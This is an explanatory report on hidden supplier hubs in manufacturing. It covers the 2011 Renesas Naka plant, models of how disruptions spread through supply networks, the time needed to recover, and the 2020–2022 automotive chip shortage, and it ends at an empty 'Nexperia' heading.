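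Both models take the number of plants as given. *Supply Disruptions and Optimal Network Structures* (Bimpikis, Candogan and Ehsani, 2019) instead models how many firms choose to enter each tier. In the model, any firm can buy from any firm in the tier above, each firm may suffer a disruption that destroys its whole output, and a firm enters if its expected profit covers a fixed cost. Models of a single market usually predict that too many firms will enter, since each newcomer takes business from the others. In a chain with disruptions, a newcomer also makes supplies steadier for the other tiers but is not paid for doing so. In one calculation with five tiers, each firm had an 80 percent chance of producing successfully, and between 16 and 33 firms entered, depending on the entry cost. Total welfare would have been highest with between 35 and 53 firms, and the shortfall reduced it by 7 to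 20 percent.

Bimpikis, Candogan and Ehsani's model supports the idea that supply chains have too few firms, but it does not explain why the bottleneck is so often far upstream. When costs are the same in every tier, the model produces an inverted pyramid, with the most firms at the raw-material end. A chip plant costs much more to set up than a factory that assembles control units, which might reverse the pattern, but the model assumes the same entry cost in every tier. It also leaves out supplier qualification, because it treats the goods of all firms in a tier as perfect substitutes.

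Firms may also invest too little in the suppliers they already have. In Elliott, Golub and Leduc's *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020), each firm needs several custom inputs and has several possible suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability *x*, which the firm can raise by spending money on it. If a firm needs *m* inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each, the share *r* of firms able to produce in a very long chain satisfies

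*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ.

The term 1 − *xr* is the chance that a given supplier cannot deliver, either because it has stopped or because the relationship has failed. The firm needs all *m* inputs, and it loses an input only if none of that input's *n* suppliers can deliver.

When each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, about 86 percent of firms can produce if supplier relationships work 85 percent of the time. If they work 84 percent of the time, no firm can, because failures build up from tier to tier. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice. It is less sudden in a chain of realistic length. With ten tiers, lowering how often relationships work from 85 to 80 percent reduces the share of working firms from 87 to 42 percent.

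Elliott and colleagues prove that, under a range of conditions, firms pursuing their own profit will spend just enough to leave the network at a precipice, where a small shock to all relationships at once, such as tighter credit, causes a collapse. A planner who cared about total welfare would never choose this point. The network in their model has no hubs, because it consists of a vast number of small firms, none of which matters by itself. The model is relevant to hubs mainly because Elliott and colleagues also find that if one product becomes fragile, so does every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

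### Why buyers do not see the shared plant

A carmaker has a contract with the maker of its control units, which has a separate contract with a chipmaker or a dealer. The carmaker normally has no right to inspect or question the chipmaker, so it has to rely on the firm in between. Toyota built its production system around this arrangement. It worked closely with its tier 1 suppliers, expected them to do the same with theirs, and left them free to choose many of their own materials and methods. According to Matsuo, this freedom helped suppliers improve their products and keep costs down. It also meant Toyota knew little about a company like Renesas, which could be four or five tiers away.

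Suppliers have reasons to keep their sources secret. A control-unit maker that names its chip plant reveals something about its costs and design. The carmaker could use the information to negotiate a lower price, buy the chip directly or help a competitor. A supplier that suspects its rivals use the same plant may be particularly reluctant to say so, since the carmaker might move orders elsewhere. After the earthquake, some suppliers would not open their records even to Toyota.

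A firm's purchasing records are little help in identifying the factory it depends on, because they typically list the part number, price, quantity and seller, which the firm needs to pay its bills. Even a company that buys chips directly may not be able to tell from these records where the chips were made. In Japan, Renesas had ten sites that made the circuits on silicon wafers and twelve others that assembled and tested the chips, so the last site to handle a chip was not the one that had made its circuits. No other factory could easily produce the microcontrollers from Naka, as Matsuo points out, but they looked easy to replace because they were standard catalogue items.

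A manufacturer that buys through a distributor may know the brand of a part but not the factory that made it. Using customs and tax records from Chile, Perello found that firms import a larger share of their goods through intermediaries when supply is riskier, because intermediaries have more diversified networks of suppliers. A firm that worries about disruption therefore has a good reason to use a distributor, but even a distributor with hundreds of suppliers may get a particular item from a single plant.

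### Did Toyota and Denso know?

Matsuo doubts that the companies overlooked their dependence on Renesas, and argues that they tolerated it because the alternatives cost too much. He has considerable circumstantial evidence. Toyota considered car electronics important enough to make some itself, so it had people who understood them. Chipmakers' customers sometimes insist on a second production site, so the remedy was also familiar. In 2009 Renesas bought 10 to 20 percent of its chips from foundries, compared with 55 percent at Texas Instruments. From 2008 to 2010, Matsuo worked with a Renesas researcher on contracts for second sources.

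The Aisin Seiki fire had also taught Toyota that a quick recovery was cheaper than precautions, and an earthquake in 2007 seemed to confirm it. The earthquake damaged a plant owned by Riken, which made 50 to 60 percent of Japan's piston rings. All of Toyota's plants stopped for three days, but its suppliers again dealt with the problem within a week. Toyota was still unprepared for damage to a chip factory that would need months to repair and whose work no one else could take over.

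Buyers customarily certify the production lines that make their chips. If Denso did so, it must have known that its line was at Naka, though not necessarily who else used it. Denso therefore probably accepted a risk it understood, at least for its own products. The evidence about Toyota is much less clear.

The evidence that carmakers didn't know about their shared suppliers comes mostly from what they said and did afterwards. Bimpikis, Fearing and Tahbaz-Salehi quote a 2012 report in *Automotive News* that Japanese carmakers thought they had hedged their risks because their suppliers spread out like the roots of a tree, then discovered that rival suppliers were using the same subcontractors. By the summer of 2011, Toyota had built a database of lower-tier suppliers that could estimate the effect of losing any factory in Japan, but it did not cover Thailand. When floods hit Thailand that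 autumn, Toyota faced possible shortages of about 100 more parts. This and the slow search for parts in March suggest that Toyota had known little about its lower tiers, although they are not evidence about the chips from Naka in particular. Managers also have a motive to claim ignorance, because it is less embarrassing than admitting that they had considered a second source and decided not to pay for it.

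The cost argument is also incomplete. Renesas found other factories to make Naka's products within months of the earthquake, so a second source was technically possible. Matsuo doesn't estimate what one would have cost before the earthquake, so it is unclear whether a second source was too expensive or the companies underestimated the danger.

Company documents from before March 2011 would be the best evidence of whether Toyota knew it depended on Naka. If it knowingly tolerated the risk, it might have a risk assessment listing Naka or a rejected quotation for a second production line. Stock records would also help, since a buyer that knew about the risk and took it seriously would have held more of Naka's chips than of chips available from several factories. Equal stocks would fit either ignorance or complacency. Logs from the first days after the earthquake could be more revealing, because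 a company that knew about its dependence would have contacted Naka at once instead of discovering the problem while working through a list of 500 parts.

Changes in purchasing after a disaster are weaker evidence. If firms had simply been unaware of their dependence, they might add suppliers once they learned of it. *Catastrophic supply chain disruptions and supply network changes* (Son, Chae and Kocabasoglu-Hillmer, 2021) uses a database of supplier relationships to compare firms affected by the earthquake with unaffected firms. Relative to the others, the affected firms ended up with fewer suppliers and customers, and their direct partners had fewer links with one another. The affected firms may have deliberately simplified their networks, had less money to look for new suppliers, or lost customers. The measures cover only direct partners, so if a control-unit maker had persuaded Renesas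 to make its chips at a second plant, the maker's number of suppliers would not have changed.

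## How far does the loss of one supplier spread, and how fast can it be replaced?

A carmaker can operate for months without its advertising agency, but it stops production within weeks without microcontrollers. How far the loss of a supplier spreads depends largely on whether its customers need the input to keep producing, and how long the loss lasts depends on how soon anyone can make the input again.

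### When production needs every input

If a product needs fixed amounts of every input, the scarcest input sets the output:

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …).

Here xᵢ is the amount of input i that the producer has, and aᵢ is the amount that goes into each unit of output. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. Suppose a carmaker has 20,000 tyres and 3,000 microcontrollers, and each car needs four tyres and one microcontroller. It has enough tyres for 5,000 cars but enough microcontrollers for only 3,000, so it can build 3,000 cars, and extra tyres would not help.

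If one input can fully take the place of another, the contributions add up instead:

output = x₁/a₁ + x₂/a₂ + …

A power station that can burn either gas or oil comes close to this. Without gas, it loses only the electricity it would have made from gas, and it can buy more oil to replace it.

Most production lies between these two formulas. The elasticity of substitution measures how far producers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. It is zero in the first formula and infinite in the second. The table uses the standard constant-elasticity formula to show what happens when a producer loses half its supply of an input that makes up 1 percent of its costs but keeps all its other inputs.

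| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0 | 50% |

Even a little flexibility removes most of the damage, so the argument over how much harm a hub can do is about the bottom two rows. The size of the loss also matters, because if the input disappears completely, output falls to zero at any elasticity of 1 or less.

Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem implies that, in an efficient economy, a small shock to one firm changes total output in proportion to the firm's sales. If a supplier with sales of 0.02 percent of GDP loses half its output, the predicted loss is 0.01 percent of GDP. But if every car needs that supplier's part, half of all car production stops too. If cars make up 2 percent of GDP, the loss is 1 percent while the stoppage lasts, a hundred times the prediction.

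The theorem fails here because losing half a supplier's output is a large shock. Its estimate uses the market price of each missing part, which is what one more part is worth to a buyer that already has enough. The carmaker in the earlier example paid $5 for a microcontroller, but once it has more car bodies than chips, another chip is worth up to the $2,000 the carmaker earns on a car.

The 1 percent is an upper limit. If only 40 percent of cars used the part, the loss would be 0.4 percent, and inventories would delay it. A 14-week stoppage at the full 1 percent rate would cost about 0.27 percent of a year's GDP, or less if carmakers made up some of the lost production later.

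### How the earthquake spread between firms

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) used the Tohoku earthquake to measure how far a loss spreads. The earthquake suited this purpose because it was severe but local, with the four worst-hit prefectures producing about 4.6 percent of Japan's output.

Carvalho and colleagues used data from Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit-reporting agency, on the yearly sales, suppliers and customers of about 750,000 firms. Each firm could name at most 24 suppliers and 24 customers, so they added the links that its partners had reported. They identified 20,861 firms with head offices in the 41 municipalities that the government had declared the disaster area.

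Carvalho and colleagues assigned every other firm a distance from the disaster. Direct customers of a stricken firm were at distance 1, their customers at distance 2, and so on, with a separate count for suppliers. They then compared these firms' sales growth with that of firms in the same industry and prefecture that were at least five links away. They left out all firms based in the four prefectures, since damaged roads and railways might have harmed those firms directly.

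In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at customers of the firms it hit than in the comparison group, and 2.8 points lower at those customers' customers. Four links down the chain, the gap was still 2.1 points. Growth was also 3.1 points lower at the hit firms' direct suppliers and 2.1 points lower at those suppliers' suppliers. There were no significant gaps in the year before the earthquake.

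Results were similar in western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and had no power shortage, so power cuts are unlikely to explain the pattern. The effect almost vanished when Carvalho and colleagues shuffled the supply links at random. The most important check included only firms with a single plant, because a company based in Osaka might own a damaged factory in the north. The estimated effect on direct customers and suppliers then fell to 2.3 points. This is probably the safer figure for the spread between firms, although single-plant firms may also differ in other ways.

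An average of 3.8 points equals about two weeks without sales. It could mean that every customer lost two weeks, or that one in seven stopped for 14 weeks while the others lost nothing. A hub would produce the second pattern, but the data cannot show which occurred because they record who supplied whom but not the product or the amount.

Carvalho and colleagues could not count Renesas, the best-known hub, as a stricken firm. Its Naka plant is in Ibaraki, which is not one of the four prefectures, and its head office was in the Tokyo area. Some of its customers may also be in the comparison group. The results therefore show how losses spread from ordinary firms, and they probably understate the total.

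"Supply Chain Disruptions: Evidence from the Great East Japan Earthquake" estimates the effect on the whole economy with a model in which firms can partly substitute one input for another. In the model, the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled it. Actual growth fell by a similar amount, from 2.6 to 2.2 percent, but other events also affected growth that year.

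Carvalho and colleagues summarise a study by Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) that combined records of natural disasters in American counties with listed companies' reports of who their customers were. A disaster at a supplier caused substantial losses at its direct customers. It also hurt those customers' other suppliers, but only if the affected supplier made a specialised input that was hard to replace. The Leontief formula predicts this, because a carmaker without chips also stops buying seats.

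Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) studied American subsidiaries of Japanese multinationals, whose output dropped sharply in the months after the earthquake. They estimated that these subsidiaries had almost no ability to replace Japanese inputs with others in the short run. Such firms may be an extreme case, since a subsidiary often exists to assemble its parent's designs.

### A risk index for every firm in a country

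Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, simulated the failure of every firm in Hungary, one at a time. They worked from value added tax records, which show how much each firm paid each other firm. Their economic systemic risk index is the share of the network's total output that would stop if one firm failed and nobody replaced it. The calculation has four steps:

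1. Remove the firm from the network.
2. Work out how much each of its customers can still produce with the inputs that remain, then do the same for the customers' customers.
3. Reduce the orders of every firm that supplied the failed firm or the firms that have cut production.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, add up the lost output, and divide it by the output of the whole network.

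For example, suppose a chip plant has sales of $1 million, two control-unit makers that depend on it sell $10 million each, and a carmaker sells $100 million. A seat maker sells $20 million of seats, all to the carmaker. The rest of the economy sells $859 million, for a total of $1 billion. Without the chip plant, the control-unit makers stop, then the carmaker, and then the seat maker, which has lost its only buyer. The lost output is $141 million, so the chip plant's index is 14.1 percent, although its own share of output is 0.1 percent. These are shares of sales, not of GDP, because sales count the chip again in the price of the control unit and the car.

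For step 2, Diem and colleagues combined the two production formulas described above. Essential inputs follow the Leontief rule, while a shortage of other inputs reduces output gradually. Suppose a tyre factory makes 100 tyres an hour and could still make 70 without any bought-in services. If it loses half its services, it can make 85. If it also loses 40 percent of its rubber, an essential input, it can make only 60, the lower of the two limits.

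In the most realistic version, 32 of the 91,595 firms each had an index of about 23 percent, and only 165 firms were above 1 percent. Treating every input as essential enlarged the top group to 66 firms, each at about 42 percent, and treating none as essential made the group disappear. The result therefore depends heavily on how many inputs are essential.

About two-thirds of the 32 firms depend on one another for critical supplies, so if one stops, they all do. The other third supply that group, directly or indirectly, so their failure has the same consequences. A small company can therefore be as dangerous as a large one, even though the largest of the 32 had about 10,000 times the trade of the smallest. Size was a good guide to the index for the great majority of firms, so Hulten's theorem is a reasonable rule of thumb for them, but it works badly for the few firms that matter most.

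The index has weaknesses that are especially serious for hidden hubs. Tax records show payments but not products, so Diem and colleagues assumed that each firm makes whatever is typical of its industry. They also assumed that physical producers need everything they buy from other physical producers, so in their model a shortage of work clothes could stop a car factory. But they treated suppliers with a small market share as easy to replace, so a small specialist that makes the only suitable version of a chip would look harmless. The records also leave out foreign factories, so a Hungarian carmaker's dependence on a plant like Naka would not appear.

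Similar groups of high-risk firms appear elsewhere. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) estimates that failure among the ten riskiest firms in Ecuador would cut output by 40 to 50 percent. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) reports a group of 65 high-risk firms in another national network. All three studies use the same index, so they share its assumptions and do not independently confirm the size of the losses.

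### Weeks and years

The Tohoku disaster is a rough check on these numbers. With more than 20,000 firms in the disaster area and power cuts across eastern Japan, the country's industrial production fell 13.4 percent in April 2011. It seems unlikely that the failure of one firm would usually do more harm than that. The index describes the worst point of a disruption, when the economy has used up its stocks and not yet found replacements, while a figure for the whole year also includes months with less disruption.

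Much of the difference comes from averaging. Toyota's output was 78 percent below the previous year in April 2011, but only about 35 percent below on average from March to August. If output in the remaining six months had matched 2010, the fall for the year would have been about 18 percent. Carmakers can also make up lost production with overtime if customers are willing to wait, which reduces the annual fall further.

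Stocks of parts delay the damage. A survey two weeks after a chip plant fails may find none, because carmakers are still installing chips made before the failure. Two months later, the same survey might find half the assembly lines idle.

Producers also become more flexible with time as they redesign parts, approve other suppliers, or change what they sell. Boehm and colleagues found an elasticity close to zero over several months, while Carvalho and colleagues, using a year's sales, estimated it at slightly above 1 for inputs from different suppliers. In the table above, that difference reduces the loss from half of output to less than 1 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the first study covers imports within multinationals and the second covers trade between Japanese firms, but one would expect the elasticity to rise with time.

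A finance ministry can reasonably plan with the annual GDP figure, but a parts maker with enough cash for two months may go bankrupt in a disruption that barely changes that figure.

### Repairing the plant or making the part elsewhere

After a disaster, supply returns either because the owner repairs the plant or because somebody makes the part elsewhere. The time to recover is the shorter of the two:

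time to recover = min(repair time, time to start production elsewhere).

After the 1997 fire at Aisin Seiki, restoring production at the plant would have been very slow, but many other firms could machine the missing brake parts, such as a small valve that regulates brake pressure. Companies across Toyota's supply network volunteered, including some that had never made the valves, and began production within days. Toyota recovered in under a week.

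Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1998) credited this recovery to trust and shared know-how among Japanese suppliers, and their explanation became the standard argument that single sourcing is safe if relationships are good. Whitney, Luo and Heller (2014), in *The Benefits and Constraints of Temporary Sourcing Diversification*, tested that explanation on the 2007 earthquake that damaged Riken's piston-ring plant. Riken was also a Japanese car supplier with close customer ties and low stocks, yet no other firm stepped in to make its rings.

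After visits and interviews at both companies, Whitney and colleagues concluded that the difference was technical. Piston rings seal the gap between piston and cylinder, and each design is made for a particular engine and needs its own production methods. Even a willing firm could not learn these quickly, so the work went into repairing Riken's own plant, which was running again within about a week.

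Two cases cannot settle the question, especially as Riken's machines had been shaken out of position while Aisin's had burnt. Riken's repairs moved so fast that other firms had little reason to try making rings. But the interviews support the technical explanation, and so does the experience at Naka, where substitution was slow despite plenty of trust. Whitney and colleagues expect recoveries like Riken's to become more common than Aisin's, because competition on cost and quality pushes suppliers towards more specialised parts and equipment.

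### Keeping designs portable

If trust is not enough, a company can prepare the technical side in advance. The University of Tokyo economist Takahiro Fujimoto lists four weaknesses to look for in a supply chain (Fujimoto 2019, *Conclusion and Practical Implications*). Buyers may depend on one site, be unable to see it, be unable to use another part, or be unable to move production of the same part, which he calls "non-portability".

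Fujimoto proposes "virtual dualization", in which a supplier keeps a single production line but prepares to move its design information, such as drawings, machining programs and settings, to another plant. An ordinary second line costs money every day, even when nobody needs it. After a disaster, engineers would retrieve the design information from the damaged line, send a copy to the other plant and set up machines there. Fujimoto suggests practising this with "evacuation drills", and choosing between repair and relocation once the damage is clear.

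Fujimoto's proposal should work best with computer-controlled machines, which can make a new part from a new program. It is harder to apply when the knowledge is built into special-purpose machinery. Chips are harder still. Renesas spent months moving some of its Naka factory's products to other factories. Fujimoto bases his proposal on case studies and acknowledges that the field still needs statistical tests.

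He also gives a way to calculate how fast each plant must recover. An assembler has to restart before its dealers run out:

days allowed for restart ≤ days of finished stock − days to make and deliver the first new products.

The calculation adds the days of a supplier's parts that the customer has in stock, subtracts the days the supplier needs to make and deliver new ones, and then continues down the tiers. It assumes the worst case, in which the disaster destroys all stocks at the damaged plant.

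Suppose dealers have 30 days of cars, about what Toyota usually holds in the United States, and a carmaker needs 10 days to make and deliver more. The carmaker must restart within 20 days of a disaster to keep dealers from running out. If it has 5 days of control units and the supplier needs 3 days to make more, the supplier must restart within 20 + 5 − 3 = 22 days. If that supplier has 20 days of microcontrollers and a chip plant needs about 60 days from restart to first shipment, the plant's limit is 22 + 20 − 60 = −18 days, so even an immediate restart would be 18 days too late.

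According to Fujimoto, Japanese manufacturers typically aim to recover within two or three weeks, which is impossible for a chip plant under these conditions. To allow for the 82 days Naka needed to restart, the control-unit maker would have to hold 82 − 22 + 60 = 120 days of chips. That is four months, in the middle of the range Renesas recommended to its customers after the earthquake. The stocks in the example are invented, but the long repair and production times account for most of the result.

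Fujimoto prefers faster production to larger stocks because speed also helps a firm compete in ordinary years. That is good advice for a factory that machines valves, but a chipmaker can do much less to shorten a process that takes two months, so its customers have little choice but to hold stocks.

### Disk drives and rare earths

The Thai floods of autumn 2011 hit an industry whose products were much easier to substitute for one another. Thailand made roughly 40 percent of the world's hard disk drives, and the floods shut the plants of Western Digital, one of the largest makers. Its rival Seagate's factories stayed dry but ran short of components from flooded suppliers. World shipments fell by more than a quarter in the last three months of the year, and prices rose sharply. Western Digital restarted production after about seven weeks, and the industry took until around the middle of 2012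 to recover.

A computer maker can usually fit one company's drive in place of another's, so the shortage raised prices for nearly all buyers, but those willing to pay could still get drives. According to McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, the more standardised a product is, the more a sudden loss of supply affects buyers through its price. The loss of a specialised part like a microcontroller affects fewer buyers, but some of them have to stop production.

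China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 disrupted supply without damage to any plant. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are essential to the strongest permanent magnets. According to *Mapping Chokepoints in the Critical Raw Materials Supply Chains*, a report by the risk-analysis firm RANE, Beijing temporarily blocked the exports after a Chinese fishing boat and the Japanese coast guard clashed near the Senkaku Islands. Beijing denied ordering a ban, and the extent of the halt is disputed. The halt still alerted governments to the danger of such cutoffs, and China has since used licensing to restrict exports far more widely, as it did in 2025.

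Gambacorta (2026) compares rare earths with hard disk drives in *Chokepoints in global supply chains*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin. He argues that concentration and a lack of substitutes can make efficient supply chains vulnerable, but that the consequences depend on the type of chokepoint. The two cases support this. After a flood, the plant's owner wants to restart as soon as possible and customers want to help. A government that withholds exports decides when the shortage ends, and it can resume exports just before a competing mine becomes profitable.

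| Loss | Repair | Production elsewhere | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisin brake valves, 1997 | Slow after the fire | Within days, at many firms | Toyota close to normal in six days |
| Riken piston rings, 2007 | About a week | None | Toyota's plants stopped for three days |
| Naka microcontrollers, 2011 | 12 weeks, and 8 more to first shipments | About a tenth of Naka's capacity by June | Normal shipments forecast after about 29 weeks |
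| Thai disk drives, 2011 | About seven weeks to the first restart | Partly, in other countries | Industry recovered in about nine months |
| Chinese rare earths, 2010 | No damage to repair | Years | Halt was temporary, but dependence continued |

A hub can be replaced quickly if other firms have suitable machines and spare capacity, the instructions are easy to transfer, and buyers will accept the new product without long tests. Replacement takes at least as long as making one batch. All of these factors favored quick replacement of Aisin's valves and worked against replacing Naka's chips. Riken's products were also hard to replace. Its stoppage was short because the plant could be repaired, but a fire there could have been far more serious.

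### Do markets adapt fast enough?

Some argue that all this overstates the importance of hubs because markets find ways around them, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. Most of the parts that Toyota lacked in April 2011 were available again by the end of May, and buyers replaced the ethylene from Kashima. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, found that US reliance on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, is much larger than trade statistics suggest, but still relatively modest overall.

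Buyers may also appear to depend on a supplier they use only out of habit. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) warns that trade data reflect past investments and preferences, so a measure based on current trade can make a convenient supplier look irreplaceable. If buyers use one plant because it is slightly cheaper, losing it will raise their costs slightly and have little other effect.

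Famous disasters are also a biased sample. They overstate the typical damage from losing a supplier, because people rarely write case studies of failures where customers switched within a day. But they may understate the worst possible damage, because the most dangerous hubs may not have failed yet.

The objection is weaker for the hubs that are hardest to replace. Customer-specific parts and expensive special equipment help concentrate supply in one plant, and they also slow down substitution.

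The successful recoveries depended partly on cooperation outside the market. The companies that helped Aisin and Renesas began work before agreeing on payment. A higher price would have directed the remaining chips to the most profitable cars, but it could not have produced more chips in April 2011, since no other plant had approved products ready. Competitors and customers cooperated because they expected to need the same help one day. They could not help a buyer cut off by a government's export ban in this way.

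Rare earths are the longest test of how fast a supplier can be replaced, and the result is mixed. After the 2010 halt, Japan financed the Australian producer Lynas, which is still in business. The American company Molycorp also expanded, but prices collapsed and it went bankrupt in 2015. Sixteen years after the halt, China still accounts for about 70 percent of mining, 90 percent of refining and 95 percent of finished permanent magnets, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a 2026 briefing that argues for more American support, forecasts that most projects outside China will reach full scale only around 2035. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise describes the countermeasures so far as limited.

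A country that uses its control of a chokepoint also harms itself. According to an article on the security website War on the Rocks, export controls lead Chinese traders to hoard material, which raises costs for China's own magnet and motor makers. Each use also strengthens foreign support for alternatives. These effects may limit how often and for how long a government uses its position, but they do not help a factory that needs magnets next month.

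The disk-drive industry adapted to the flood but became more concentrated, because mergers agreed before the flood reduced the number of makers from five to three. According to *How a Hard Drive Is Made in 2026* (2026), by the data-recovery company Gillware, two of the three had sold nearly all their high-capacity drives for 2026 in advance, mostly to AI data centres. Prices of ordinary drives rose by about half within months. Demand caused this shortage, but buyers had few other suppliers to turn to, as they had after the flood.

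Some motors work without rare-earth magnets. Induction motors need no permanent magnets, and other types can use ferrite, a cheaper magnetic material. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had begun asking its equipment suppliers for motors without rare earths. These motors may be larger, less efficient or less precise, so suppliers would have to redesign their machines around them. They could realistically replace rare-earth motors over several years, but would be of little use in a sudden shortage.

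## What did the chip shortage of 2020–2022 add?

The shortages at Aisin, Riken and Naka each began with a damaged factory. In the chip shortage of 2020–2022, carmakers around the world stopped assembly lines while nearly all chip factories were running, many at full capacity. The carmakers had lost their place in the queue at factories that most of them had never dealt with.

### How the orders disappeared

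When the pandemic spread in early 2020, car sales collapsed and carmakers shut their plants. They also cancelled orders for parts, including chips (Hodgson, 2021, *Out of the frying pan and into the fire*). According to Bloomberg's *A Year of Poor Planning Led to Carmakers’ Massive Chip Shortage* (2021), the cancellations passed through several firms. Carmakers buy from tier 1 parts makers such as Bosch and Continental, which buy chips from companies such as NXP and Infineon. These companies make some chips themselves and order the rest from foundries such as TSMC, which are therefore usually in tier 3. The parts makers, wary of building up stocks, cancelled orders that would have gone to the foundries in the first half of 2020. The foundries gave the capacity to makers of phones and other gadgets, which people at home were buying in large numbers.

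Demand for cars recovered sooner than carmakers expected. A foundry that Bloomberg does not name told all its customers in the third quarter of 2020 that it might be time to order more, and the automotive customers were the last to do so. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that automotive orders were still falling that quarter and recovered suddenly in the fourth. Since a chip takes about three months to make, an order placed in December would arrive in March at the earliest, and only if the foundry had room. By January 2021, Ford, Toyota, Nissan, Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler had all cut output.

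This account comes largely from the chipmakers' side, which had an interest in blaming the carmakers. The carmakers complained that chipmakers favoured consumer electronics, their main source of sales and profits. Both complaints may be fair, since carmakers could have given up their place in the queue and foundries could then have served other customers first.

Orders at a foundry can fall much further than car production, as an invented example shows. Suppose a carmaker uses 1,000 chips a week, and the parts maker and the chip company each keep four weeks' stock and spread any change in it over four weeks. If car production falls by 20 percent, the parts maker needs only 800 chips a week and also wants to cut its stock from 4,000 to 3,200, so it orders 600 a week. The chip company sees only that its customer's orders have fallen from 1,000 to 600, so it cuts its own stock from 4,000 to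 2,400 and orders 200 a week from the foundry, 80 percent fewer than before.

If car production returns to 1,000 after four weeks, the parts maker orders 1,200 a week to cover production and refill its stock. The chip company then orders 1,800, nine times as many as the week before. Operations researchers call this the bullwhip effect. Each firm acts sensibly on the orders it receives, but none can tell whether a smaller order means that fewer cars are being built or that customers are cutting their stocks. In the real chain, the foundries had also sold the capacity to someone else in the meantime.

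### Why car chips could not catch up

Foundries made no automotive microcontrollers in 2010, but chip companies had since moved much of this work to them to avoid the cost of new factories. Renesas also wanted a backup in case of another disaster at Naka. The move gave competing chip companies the same supplier. The research firm IHS Markit estimated in early 2021 that TSMC made about 70 percent of the world's automotive microcontrollers. Carmakers therefore depended heavily on TSMC, but cars brought in only about 3 percent of its revenue in 2020.

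Most car chips are mature chips, made with older processes and often on equipment that chipmakers paid off long ago. The chips sell cheaply, so a new plant would take a long time to earn back its cost, and a foundry would want years of guaranteed orders before building one. According to McKinsey's *Coping with the auto semiconductor shortage*, carmakers typically offered binding commitments of a few weeks to a few months, while other industries signed longer contracts.

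Foundries had little spare capacity. EE Times' *Auto industry chip shortages reflect wider shortfall* quotes UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, as saying that its plants were running at 100 percent of capacity. UMC raised its planned investment from $1 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021. TSMC planned to spend $25 billion to $28 billion, up from $17.2 billion, but said that about 80 percent of it would go to its most advanced processes. TSMC also reallocated existing capacity to carmakers, which could help them only by leaving less for its other customers.

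### The accidents

Three accidents made the shortage worse. In October 2020 a fire wrecked a plant in south-western Japan owned by Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM), which made audio and sensor chips. In February 2021 power cuts after a winter storm in Texas forced Samsung, NXP and Infineon to stop their plants in Austin, which took weeks to recover. On 19 March 2021 a fire broke out in Renesas's plant at Naka.

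The Naka plant accounted for about 6 percent of the world's automotive chip output, according to a Barclays estimate in Bloomberg Businessweek. That figure is not comparable with the plant's 20 percent share in 2010, which counted only microcontrollers. Renesas restarted the damaged line on 17 April, within the one-month target it had set after the earthquake, but did not return to full capacity until 24 June.

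Carmakers were already cutting output in January, before the freeze and the Naka fire, so neither event started the shortage. The AKM fire came before those cuts but after the cancellations. Carmakers were also missing chips for everything from brakes to windscreen wipers, a much wider range than one plant would have supplied. Tor Hough of the research firm Elm Analytics told Bloomberg that "it's not one batch of chips that went bad".

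If Naka had produced nothing for 100 days, the loss would have been about 1.6 percent of a year's automotive chips. That figure probably understates the damage, since a car needs all its chips and other factories had no spare capacity to help. Two further strains were unrelated to accidents. ASE, a large chip-packaging company, could not expand as planned because a supplier delivered equipment late, and in December 2020 the United States blacklisted the Chinese foundry SMIC.

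### Counting the lost cars

Estimates of the damage rose throughout 2021. *Automotive semiconductor shortages result from a perfect storm*, a page by the electronics distributor Mouser, cites an early forecast by the consulting firm AlixPartners that carmakers would build 1.5 million to 5 million fewer vehicles that year. In April, Bloomberg Businessweek put the sales at risk at about $60 billion. AlixPartners raised its estimate in May and again in September. In 2023, S&P Global Mobility, which forecasts car production, looked back at the shortage and estimated an even higher figure.

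| Date of estimate | Source | Loss in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | AlixPartners | 1.5–5 million vehicles |
| April 2021 | Bloomberg Businessweek | $60 billion in sales |
| May 2021 | AlixPartners | 3.9 million vehicles, $110 billion |
| September 2021 | AlixPartners | 7.7 million vehicles, $210 billion |
| July 2023 | S&P Global Mobility | 9.5 million vehicles, and 3 million more in 2022 |

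All these figures depend on a model. Nobody can count cars that carmakers did not build, so each firm compares output with what it thinks the industry would have produced with enough chips. That baseline is uncertain for a year that also had lockdowns and other shortages. The sales figures are not independent evidence. AlixPartners' September estimate works out at about $27,000 a vehicle, which suggests that it multiplied lost vehicles by an average price. But carmakers charged more for the cars they did build and gave scarce chips to their more profitable models. General Motors reported a record adjusted operating profit for 2021.

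Some of the vehicles were delayed rather than lost. The forecasting firm AutoForecast estimated that the shortage had affected 109,710 of Ford's F-series pickups, but Ford was building some trucks without the missing chips and parking them until the chips arrived. The industry seems to have lost production of roughly 8 to 10 million vehicles in 2021, about a tenth of what it might have built.

The shortage also lasted much longer than the industry had predicted. In January 2021 the head of the American carmakers' lobby expected the effects to last through the first half of the year and perhaps into the third quarter. By December, PCIM's *These are the latest developments on the chip shortage in 2021* (2021) reported that Ford's chief executive expected the shortage to last until 2023.

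### Nexperia

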